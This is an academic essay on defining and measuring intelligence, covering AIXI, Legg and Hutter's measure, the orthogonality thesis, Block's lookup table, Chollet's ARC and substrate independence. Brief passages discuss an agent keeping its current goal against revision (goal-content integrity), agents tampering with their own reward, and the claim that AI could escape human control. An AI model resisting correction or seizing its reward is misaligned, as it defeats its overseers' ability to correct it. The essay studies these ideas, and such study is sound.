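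An AIXI built with one reference machine can score almost as low as possible when we measure it with another. For any AIXI, we can choose a measure on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that policy scores almost as high as AIXI. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence and cannot have an invariance theorem.

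One can object that nobody would choose such strange machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define one by how easily machines can simulate one another, but found that this method gives no unique answer. Requiring a short translator between our machine and a standard machine would still leave us to choose the standard machine.

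Another possible solution is to change the agent. The dogmatic AIXI fails because it doesn't explore, whereas Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp makes itself explore. With any reference machine, BayesExp's performance, averaged over time, approaches the best that is still possible from the situation it has reached. But it must sometimes try actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward. It may also fall into a trap where even the best policy earns little. More exploration may make an agent less dependent on its initial assumptions, but we still need a reference machine to calculate its score.

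### Why should simple environments count for more?

Even with a sensible reference machine, the simplest environments dominate the sum. In the example with three environments, an agent that goes from total failure at chess to perfect play adds only 0.001 to its score. The agent could gain as much by raising its value in the two-bit environment from 0.800 to 0.804.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They also find the word "simplicity" vague, and point out that simple and complex things exist together throughout nature, as cells combine into plants and people into nations. They accept that simplicity can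 matter when choosing an algorithm, because simpler algorithms may need less computation, but that does not make the world more likely to be simple.

Kolmogorov complexity is precisely defined once we choose a reference machine, but Leike and Hutter's results show how much depends on that choice. Dominitz and Manski's objection to the weights is therefore hard to dismiss. They regard Legg and Hutter's formula as one example of Bayesian decision theory, which averages over possibilities using subjective probabilities. Other methods, such as *maximin* and *minimax regret*, don't need probabilities. Maximin judges each option by its worst result. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best available option in each environment, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

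These rules rank our two agents differently. By maximin they are equal, since each has a lowest value of 0.1. By minimax regret the chess specialist wins, because it is never more than 0.7 behind, while the generalist is 0.9 behind at chess. We cannot determine from decision theory which rule is most intelligent.

Legg and Hutter have a partial reply. The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s, imply that no method is better than any other on average if all possible problems count equally. Any measure that distinguishes good agents from bad ones must therefore give some environments more weight than others. This justifies unequal weights, but it doesn't justify the particular weights that Legg and Hutter use.

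*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) keeps most of the definition but drops the single score. It describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and argues that any single scale for this ability would be arbitrary. On this view, we could say that the generalist is better at simple games and the specialist better at chess without deciding which is more intelligent overall.

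### Turning the definition into a test

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, but researchers can estimate it by testing agents in a sample of environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated random programs in a language with only a few commands and used each program as an environment. Longer programs are less likely to come up by chance, so this method gives simple environments more weight without calculating their Kolmogorov complexity, K. Legg and Veness discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. They also ran each program twice, once with the sign of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

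They tested a random agent, an agent that only tracked the average reward for each action, several versions of a standard learning algorithm called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. When each test lasted 100,000 turns, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter tests MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns a more complex model of its environment, which takes longer. Giving it more computation for planning consistently raised its score.

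The test also gives some idea of how much simple environments dominate in practice. Almost 40 per cent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more, and once programs reached 30 symbols, Legg and Veness could not make sense of many of the environments. Small changes to the reference machine made little difference to the results. This is encouraging, but they tried only one basic type of machine and described the result as a single data point.

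Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave the same test to 20 students and staff from a university department and to a computer program running a basic version of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. The test used seven environments, each with three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around in repeating patterns and left positive or negative rewards in the cells they visited. Participants had to work out which character was which and where it would go next. They had 20 moves in the smallest environment and 80 in the largest.

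Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and random moves would earn 0 on average. The people averaged 0.237 and the program 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both tended to do worse when the characters' patterns were more complex, and this tendency was stronger for the program.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough, because they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. The conditions partly favoured Q-learning, since the researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings to find one that suited this kind of environment. But they thought the main problem was the choice of environments. Giving most of the weight to simple patterns leaves little room for complex interaction, social skills or building on earlier knowledge, all of which people are good at.

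Legg and Veness offered a different explanation. The cells and patterns did not come from a general-purpose programming language, so in their view the test differed considerably from universal intelligence. They suspected that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

Both explanations are plausible, but both start from the belief that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. If researchers reject a test whenever it contradicts their existing ranking, it can't provide independent evidence for that ranking. Legg and Hutter had already suggested in 2007 that people's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. On that view, the test may have measured something real but rather different from what we usually mean by intelligence.

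### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

Legg and Hutter's framework does not restrict what earns a reward. An environment could reward an agent for curing a disease, winning at chess or counting grains of sand. This fits the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will*. It states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, along which a point can move independently.

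Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, argues that people often confuse it with two stronger claims: that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly, and that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. Neither follows from the fact that a highly intelligent agent could have the goal of counting grains of sand. How designers build or train a system might make some combinations much more common than others.

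Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the thesis is true only of *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. *General* intelligence, of the kind humans have, also includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. Someone who grew up with the sole aim of counting sand could ask whether it was worth doing and decide to stop. AIXI cannot do this, because its goal is always to maximise the reward it receives.

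Müller and Cannon criticise an argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. They think its claim that AI could escape human control relies on a notion of general intelligence, while its claim that such an AI could have any goal relies on a notion of instrumental intelligence. They think the second claim needs substantial new arguments if it is also about general intelligence.

Defenders of the thesis can accept much of this. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* suggests that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be a better term than "intelligence", which has too many connotations. Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense, using the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild discomfort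 on a Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent might be unable to understand them and still be excellent at reaching its goals.

Reflection also has to start from something the agent already cares about. A sand-counter that considers giving up counting can predict that less sand would then be counted, so its present goal gives it a reason not to change. Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity* and lists some exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt a final goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it.

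Müller and Cannon can point out that people do change their goals after reflection. Bostrom suggests that this may often happen because people don't know exactly what their final goals are. Someone who gives up a career to look after a sick parent may have discovered what they cared about all along. This explanation is possible but hard to test, because we can redescribe almost any change of goal as a discovery about an older one. The defence of orthogonality is therefore strong if intelligence means planning ability, but weaker if it means everything that people mean by the word.

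Keeping an agent's reward outside its control also has a practical purpose. Legg and Hutter note that an agent with complete control over its own reward could always give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. Every agent that did this would get a perfect score, making the measure meaningless. The formula does not distinguish this kind of tampering from reflecting on a goal, although the two are different.

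The formula also fits the orthogonality thesis imperfectly, because it tests only one final goal, collecting reward. Leike and Hutter describe a twin of AIXI that tries to receive as little reward as possible. It predicts and plans just as well as AIXI but gets the lowest possible score. The score depends on which goal we assume, as with the triangle that might be trying to avoid the red balloon.

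A 2025 proposal tries to avoid this problem by calling an agent intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve goals that are useful for almost any final goal. It builds on another of Bostrom's ideas, *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to make staples would both benefit from plenty of energy, so we could compare how well they obtain it without deciding which product matters.

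An agent's final goal still affects its score under this proposal. An impatient agent may neglect to build up resources because it wants results now, and an agent whose goal is to die as soon as possible will score badly however cleverly it pursues that goal. The proposal also favours ambitious agents. A cat that wants only to spend the afternoon undisturbed under the bed has little use for extra energy, so it could achieve its goal every day and still get a low score.

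## The giant lookup table: is behaviour enough?

If intelligence is just success at goals, it should not matter how a system arrives at its actions. Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, tried to refute this kind of view by imagining a machine that converses as sensibly as a person for an hour by looking up every reply in a list. Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". According to McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, John McCarthy had already mentioned the idea in passing in 1956 and held, with Claude Shannon, that a definition of thinking must involve how a machine arrives at its responses.

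### Block's machine

In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The result depends partly on how easily the judge is fooled, so Block considered defining conversational intelligence more strictly, as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

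People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers could in principle list all those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block's argument is then:

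1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything a judge might type.
2. The machine has no intelligence, because it only matches strings of text.
3. Therefore the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

Block calls this conclusion *psychologism*. To support the second premise, Block describes a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. The brilliance of his play comes from the grandmasters, just as the intelligence of the machine's replies comes from its programmers. Block adds that an identical machine created by accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. Block argues that intelligence requires some "richness" of processing, but admits that he can't say what that consists of.

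The argument extends beyond conversation. If the senses can register only a finite number of differences in a given time, a robot could have a stored response to everything it might see or hear. Block's objection therefore applies to any definition that counts only outcomes, including Legg and Hutter's. A table for the cat that hides from the vet would contain "hide" for a history in which someone has just said "vet", and also for one in which the owner has spelt the word out before several trips to the clinic and is now spelling it again. The cat would seem to have learnt what the spelling meant, although nothing in the table had changed.

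### A table larger than the universe

Suppose the judge can choose from 1,000 remarks at every turn. The table needs 1,000 entries for the first turn, a million for the second and 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ for the thirtieth. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even with one atom per entry, the table would need the atoms of ten billion such universes. Block's rough estimate for an hour-long test was 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 turns, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

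Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation the largest physically possible table could cover. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information per word, speech carries nearly 17 bits a second, so every extra second makes the table about 100,000 times larger. Shieber generously allowed one bit of storage for every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. Even then, a table as big as the universe would cover only 37 seconds of conversation. Signals would take billions of years to cross that table, and one small enough to reply in time could cover only about 27 seconds.

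Shieber concludes that memorising machines are no objection to the Turing Test. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible to be a counterexample to a definition of what intelligence *is*. Similarly, defining a square as a shape with four equal sides would be wrong even if nobody had ever drawn a rhombus.

Both can be right, because a test and a definition serve different purposes. McDermott cites Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing was proposing a practical test, not a definition. The physical impossibility of a giant lookup table is a good defence of such a test, since anything that talks sensibly for an hour in our universe must be doing more than looking up replies. But Legg and Hutter offered a definition, so they need a different answer to the lookup table objection.

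### Accepting the table as intelligent

Legg and Hutter call the objection worrisome, but they accept that a giant lookup table with a high enough score would count as intelligent. An agent with a very high score can, by definition, succeed in a wide range of environments, whatever is inside it. A finite table could come as close as we like to any agent's universal intelligence, because very late rewards and very complex environments hardly affect the score.

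This answer is consistent, and it suits anyone who only wants to know what a system can do. If such a table ran a hospital, the patients would do as well as under a brilliant doctor. The drawback is that intelligence no longer explains success. If intelligence just is success, then saying that a doctor diagnoses well *because* she is intelligent, as we usually do, explains nothing.

McDermott argues that the table might be intelligent even if inner processes matter. If scientists had a working computer model of a human mind, automatic rules for speeding up programs could in principle transform it into a table, without anyone having to think of the replies. McDermott thinks we should then grant the table whatever mental states we granted the original model, so we cannot simply assume that it lacks intelligence.

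This is a good answer to the claim that the table's intelligence must belong to its programmers. It is weaker against Block's claim about elementary processing, because transforming a program can preserve its answers while removing the process that made it intelligent. Similarly, a cook could replace the steps of a recipe with ready-made ingredients, one at a time, until the meal tasted the same but making it only involved opening a packet.

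### Requiring a compact process

Another reply is to count sensible behaviour as intelligent only if the system avoids an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources it needs. Block reports that Dennett favoured this amendment. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains its appeal by arguing that, to understand how a compact program could converse as well as the table, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. But he is reluctant to conclude that, when two programs behave identically, one has a mind and the other does not *because* of how their size grows with the length of the conversation.

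Block points out that the amendment concedes the main point, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. The amendment also faces a dilemma. If a system only has to postpone the combinatorial explosion until the conversation ends, a smaller table combined with tricks might qualify, especially if it only had to match a bored and rambling person. If a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because our brains may also use methods that would become unmanageable on longer tasks. Shieber's figures make it unlikely that a pure table could postpone the explosion for long enough, but they do not rule out a hybrid of table and tricks.

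The dilemma arises from drawing a sharp line. Two more recent definitions treat efficiency as a matter of degree.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*. For each task, a system's score is roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet measures the last three terms relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. *Priors* are the part of that program that the system's initial state supplies. *Experience* is the relevant new information the system receives during training. *Generalisation difficulty* is the part still missing given the initial state and the simplest program that handles all the training examples. The full definition averages over possible courses of training and over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight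 to the tasks we value more.

Suppose the shortest adequate program for a task is 1,000 bits long and the task has a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Two learners start with 100 bits of relevant prior knowledge each, and both reach a skill of 1. The faster learner needs 300 bits of experience and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.25. The slower one needs 700 bits and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.625. Block's machine has every answer from the start, so the generalisation difficulty it faces is close to zero, which makes its score close to zero too.

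Chollet's formula excludes the table that only seems to learn, because it counts the table's entries as priors. Requiring a system to cope with new situations would not be enough to exclude it, because a complete table has an entry for every situation.

Chollet also built a test on this idea, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private so that developers could not build in the answers. The tasks assume only knowledge that Chollet thinks humans are born with, for example that objects persist and that agents pursue goals efficiently.

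Goals remain part of this definition, because every task has a scoring function. But Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, and calls only the learning system intelligent. On this view Block's table is a skill program, and the intelligent system is the team that wrote it. A less welcome consequence is that if a doctor can no longer learn new skills but still diagnoses unfamiliar cases well, her present abilities count as great skill but not as intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that our whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition.

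### Intelligence density

*Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 does not contain the answer to 13 × 12. A program that multiplies can work it out, even though it matches the table on every question the table covers. So even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to ask how a real system works. A system can also switch from one method to the other. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a neural network that first memorised answers in modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, then learnt a general method and discarded what it had memorised.

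Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns this difference into a formula. A system's *intelligence density* is the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, *N*, divided by the length of its full description in bits, *C*:

density = log₂ *N* ÷ *C*

Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not shorten the description of the other. For multiplication, Choi counts one output for each pair of numbers. This slightly overstates *N*, since 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 give the same answer.

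A multiplication table for numbers from 0 to 9 has 100 entries of 7 bits, so its density is log₂ 100 ÷ 700 = 0.0095. Choi estimates that a program containing this table and the rules for longer numbers takes about 800 bits. The comparison below extends Choi's example and gives each entry enough bits to store the largest product.

| Digits in each number | Length of table | Density of table | Length of program | Density of program |
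|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 bits | 0.0095 | 800 bits | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 140,000 bits | 0.000095 | 800 bits | 0.017 |
| 3 | 20 million bits | 0.000001 | 800 bits | 0.025 |
| 100 | about 10²⁰³ bits | about 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 800 bits | 0.83 |

For single digits the table does slightly better, since the extra rules are not needed. As the numbers get longer, the table's density falls towards zero while the program's keeps rising. Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if its number of independent outputs can grow without limit while its description stays the same length. A table covering every 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary has a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

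Intelligence density clearly separates memorising from calculating, but it is a poor measure of intelligence as a whole. Choi accepts that specialised machines can have a higher density than a brain, whose description is long because it covers so many subjects. The formula also does not measure whether the outputs are correct. A program that consistently gave wrong answers could score as well as one that multiplied properly, and Choi would call it a powerful but poorly calibrated generaliser. Anyone who thinks intelligence is success at goals would have to add a measure of success, as Chollet does.

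### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks only English sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that seem to come from a native speaker. Searle argued that neither the man nor the whole system understands Chinese, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

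Block's argument is about intelligence, and it applies to one very simple kind of processing. He expects that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems could be intelligent in its own right. Searle's argument is about whether the symbols mean anything to the system, and it applies to every program, however compact or sophisticated.

Choi objects that Searle's rulebook cannot be just a lookup table. There are infinitely many arithmetic questions in Chinese, so a finite book that could answer them all would have to contain general methods. But Searle could agree and still deny that anything in the room understands the answers. Legg and Hutter do not need to settle that question, because they require only that the system as a whole can succeed widely enough.

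### Organisation and material

Block's argument that inner processes matter does not imply that intelligence depends on what a system is made of. His condition for intelligence rules out certain kinds of processing without requiring any particular kind. He imagines Martians who behave just like us but whose minds work quite differently, and thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Searle, by contrast, thought that understanding requires the causal powers of biological neurons.

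The lookup table fails this condition in every material, including paper, magnetic tape and silicon chips. Block also considers a person with an extraordinary memory who recites replies prepared by brilliant philosophers. This person stores the table in living neurons, but the brilliance of the replies is still the philosophers'. Likewise, the multiplication program is 800 bits long whether a clerk follows it with a pencil or a chip runs it. Chollet's priors and experience are also amounts of information, and they would be the same for the same learning process in any material.

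Requiring an intelligent system to have a certain organisation is therefore compatible with substrate independence, since two systems with the same organisation will both meet the requirement or both fail it, whatever they are made of. The requirement conflicts only with the stronger view that organisation does not matter either, which is built into the definition of universal intelligence. Jaeger denies that a computer program can have the right organisation, but that is a separate question.

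## Octopuses and artificial neurons: does the material matter?

If intelligence requires a certain organisation, which materials can support it? Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's slogan that "matter doesn't matter" to computation, intelligence or consciousness. In his 2003 argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, Bostrom similarly assumed that mental states can occur in a broad class of materials, as long as the right computations take place.

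There are four main arguments for substrate independence. Most of them were originally about pain, hunger or consciousness, so they may prove less about intelligence than they seem to.

### Can an octopus be hungry?

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that mental states simply are brain states, a view called the identity theory. Hilary Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), objected:

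1. If hunger is a brain state, all hungry animals share some physical and chemical state.
2. Octopuses and humans both get hungry.
3. A hungry octopus and a hungry human very probably do not share such a state.
4. Therefore hunger is probably not a brain state.

Identity theorists claimed that *every* mental state is a brain state, so a single counterexample, whether hunger or some other mental state, would refute them. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that one exists. Philosophers call a state *multiply realisable* if it can occur in physically different systems.

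Putnam's alternative was *functionalism*, which defines a mental state by what it does: its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. He imagined a table giving the probability of each change of state. A very simple one for hunger might look like this:

| Current state | Food in sight? | Behaviour | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sated | No | Rests | Sated (80%) or hungry (20%) |
| Sated | Yes | Ignores it | Sated (80%) or hungry (20%) |
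| Hungry | No | Searches | Hungry (100%) |
| Hungry | Yes | Eats | Sated (70%) or hungry (30%) |

Any state that has the role of "hungry" in this table is hunger, whether it consists of neurons or computer chips. In his own account of pain, Putnam also required the organism to have something like a ranking of preferences and to be able to learn from experience, so it would already be an agent that pursues goals.

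Putnam admitted that his third premise could be false. Octopuses and mammals evolved their eyes separately, yet the eyes have almost identical structures, so evolution might also have produced the same state of hunger twice. *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (Polger and Shapiro, 2023) describes another early reply, from Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis, that human hunger and octopus hunger might be two different states, each identical to a brain state in its own species.

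That reply does not undermine a definition of intelligence as success at goals, because an octopus and a human can both find food in an unfamiliar place, whether or not they share any mental state. But the octopus is poor evidence for substrate independence, because its brain is also made of neurons. The octopus shows that brains with very different layouts can reach similar goals. To extend the conclusion to silicon, Putnam needs hypothetical machines or aliens.

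### What coins and cheques have in common

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, based his argument on the success of sciences such as economics and psychology, which do not use the vocabulary of physics. His example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people will spend that one and keep the other. People have paid with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and cheques. These payments have nothing interesting in common physically, but economists can still make true generalisations about them.

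Fodor argued that useful generalisations often cover events whose physical descriptions have nothing in common, and that this does not affect whether the generalisations are true. He added that sciences like economics largely look for such generalisations. Psychology could therefore have laws that apply to organisms and machines alike. Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event, and denied only that physics has a category that matches "payment".

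He did not regard this as a proof, because every psychological category could still turn out to match a physical one. But he thought such a match increasingly unlikely, since machines might one day fit psychological descriptions without having neurons.

Applied to intelligence, Fodor's argument mainly supports the study of goal-seeking in general. "Agents repeat actions that have brought them rewards" might be a good generalisation about rats and computer programs, and nobody would need to find a physical property they share. But the argument doesn't show which materials can support such behaviour. Even money has to be made of something that lasts, so ice cubes wouldn't work as savings in a warm country.

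### Any computer can run any program

The next argument comes from the theory of computation. Alan Turing described a *universal* machine, which can carry out the work of any other computing machine if it has the right program and enough storage. Ordinary digital computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory. The argument is:

1. Any universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory.
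2. Some program would make a computer behave intelligently.
3. Therefore any universal computer could behave intelligently, whatever its material.

Tegmark used the first premise to conclude that "computation is substrate independent". The second premise needs separate support. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that some functions are not computable in Turing's sense. Brains may also depend on processes that a digital computer can only approximate, whether continuous, random or chaotic (where tiny differences soon have large effects).

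An approximate simulation may be enough for intelligence. A simulation of next month's weather will differ from the real weather but can still produce realistic storms, and a simulated chess player may choose different moves from the person it imitates and win just as often. A simulated calculation also gives a real answer. Simulation may not be enough for consciousness, however. Thagard remarks that simulated ocean waves are not wet, and simulating pain may similarly not produce any feeling of pain.

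The weakness of the argument is the phrase "given enough time and memory". Thagard gives round figures of 86 billion neurons in a human brain, each sending signals to about 10,000 others, often more than 100 times a second. At 100 times a second, that makes 8.6 × 10¹⁶ signals per second. A clerk who worked out one signal a second with pencil and paper would need about 2.7 billion years to simulate one second of brain activity. The clerk and a fast computer could be running the same program, but the clerk would be far too slow to act on the results in time.

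Legg and Hutter's framework leaves out this problem because its environment always waits for the agent to act, whereas in most real environments an answer that comes too late is a failure. By their measure, the clerk would be as intelligent as the person being simulated.

### One neuron at a time

In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a person's brain cells with chips, one after another. The philosopher David Chalmers later developed the idea. The argument is:

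1. For any neuron, there could be a chip that gives the same output for every input.
2. Replacing a neuron with such a chip would not affect how the rest of the brain behaves.
3. Therefore surgeons could replace every neuron, and the person would behave exactly as before.

If intelligence is success at goals, the person with a silicon brain would be just as intelligent, because they would do just as well at work and at chess. A conclusion about consciousness needs a further premise, that experience could not fade away while behaviour stayed the same. Seth reports Block's objection that this begs the question. If consciousness depends on neurons, experience would change during the operation, even if the person failed to notice. This objection doesn't affect the conclusion about intelligence, which depends mainly on whether such chips are possible.

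In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that artificial neurons may not be able to replace biological ones, because biological neurons do much more than send electrical pulses. They change their own future responses, so a replacement would have to change in the same way. They also react to chemicals that travel outside the usual connections between cells, such as nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes. According to Seth, a silicon replacement would have to detect nitric oxide in an unfeasibly large number of places. Seth also cites a 2023 finding that some neurons' pulses help protect them from a build-up of harmful molecules, so signalling is part of how these cells stay alive.

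The more jobs a neuron does, the fewer things could do all of them, and perhaps only another neuron could. Simulating the chemistry does not avoid the problem, because simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. Thagard compares replacing neurons to replacing hearts, which have a much simpler job than brains. Surgeons first implanted one type of artificial heart in 1982, but decades later they still used such hearts only temporarily because of problems with durability, power supply and rejection by the immune system.

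This is a strong objection to the first premise, but it concerns exact replacements, and a machine can reach a goal without copying any neuron. Cao doubts that all the mental states of a typical person could occur in another material. She is neutral or even optimistic about very specific abilities tested under restricted conditions, and cites computer models of vision as a success.

Cao also warns against confusing a result with the process behind it. An answer is the same whether someone speaks it or a screen displays it, but this does not show that the reasoning could happen in a different material. Anyone who defines intelligence by results can accept this point, because they only need the machine to find the answer. Someone who requires a particular kind of inner process, as Block does, must also ask whether that process needs everything a neuron does or only some of it.

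### Are real cases as different as they seem?

Critics of Putnam and Fodor also doubt that nature contains many good examples of multiple realisation. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers compare minds loosely but brains in fine detail. As Cao explains their argument, if we describe pain broadly enough for humans and octopuses to share it, and describe their brains just as broadly, we will find that their brains have a lot in common too. If we describe their brains in detail, we should also describe their pain in detail, and we may find that it differs.

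Bechtel and Mundale also thought that the success of brain mapping counted against multiple realisation, a claim that *Neuroscience and multiple realization* (2009) disputes. Others, in support of multiple realisation, point to the brain's ability to reorganise itself, for example after an injury. In *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, Maimon and Hemmo (2022) question that evidence, arguing that such changes rely on mechanisms the brain already had.

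Polger and Shapiro set a stricter test in an earlier book. Two systems count as a case of multiple realisation only if they perform relevantly the same function in relevantly different ways. A clockwork watch and a quartz watch pass because they both keep time but use different methods. Two clockwork watches with the same design fail, even if one has brass gears and the other steel. Polger and Shapiro argue that human and octopus vision also fails the test.

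This is a serious challenge to Putnam's case against the identity theory, but a much weaker one to substrate independence. The brass and steel watches are not a case of multiple realisation, but they do show that a watch does not need brass gears. Similarly, Seth says that a different material could in principle support a mind by working in exactly the same way as a brain, although he doubts that any could.

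In their 2023 paper, Polger and Shapiro suggest that philosophers find multiple realisation obvious because they already think of minds as computers. But describing something as a computation does not make it one. We could describe digestion as a function that turns undigested food into digested food, but nobody would conclude that a stomach is a computer. This is a good reason not to infer from computer models that brains run programs. A computer might still match what brains achieve, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

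### What it costs to change materials

Thagard's main argument is that real information processing depends on energy, and how a system uses energy depends on its material, so information processing depends on material. Thagard admits that this is not strictly deductive. A letter depends on a postman and the postman depends on his breakfast, but the contents of the letter do not depend on what he ate. Thagard therefore concludes only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases.

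Brains and computers certainly differ in how much power they use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart estimated in 2020 that an artificial neural network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, 25 million times as much. *Neuromorphic* chips, which imitate some features of brains, use far less. IBM's TrueNorth chip has a million artificial neurons and can process 46 billion signals a second on 0.07 watts.

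Thagard presents these chips as further evidence that material matters. But most neuromorphic chips use conventional silicon, so their advantage over ordinary chips comes largely from how their parts are organised. The energy argument also concerns efficiency more than ability. A machine that needs a power station can still reach its goals if it gets enough power, and Thagard accepts that AI is possible. Energy use limits what a machine can do when nobody can supply enough energy, or when the machine has to carry its own.

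The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), develops this kind of argument further. She calls a system *practically medium independent* if there is a formal description of it that meets two conditions:

- Engineers could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material.
- The description accounts for all the system's known capacities.

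A digital computer meets both, but in Chirimuuta's view the brain probably does not. Standard artificial neural networks can be built, but they leave out the brain's chemical signals and reproduce only some of its capacities. A model that described every molecule might account for everything the brain can do, but no computer could run it at a realistic scale.

Chirimuuta explains why with the example of using an arm to send signals. If only "up" and "down" count as signals, each position carries one bit of information. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, each position carries four bits, because 2⁴ = 16. However, the 16-angle code is more vulnerable to error and harder to transfer to another medium. A lamp that is either on or off could replace the arm in the two-position code but not in the 16-angle one. Chirimuuta argues that living things had to economise on energy and materials, so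 evolution would have favoured signals that exploit the particular properties of living cells. Such signals are hard to reproduce in anything else.

The philosopher Zoe Drayson replies that the physical properties of neurons affect how they compute, but that a computation is still a formal process that could in principle take place in something other than neurons. This is compatible with Chirimuuta's claim, which is about what is feasible. A harder question is how many of the physical details matter. Evolution may have used thousands of chemical details that a simpler description could safely ignore. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists have not settled this, and cites a very simple model of part of the visual system that performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

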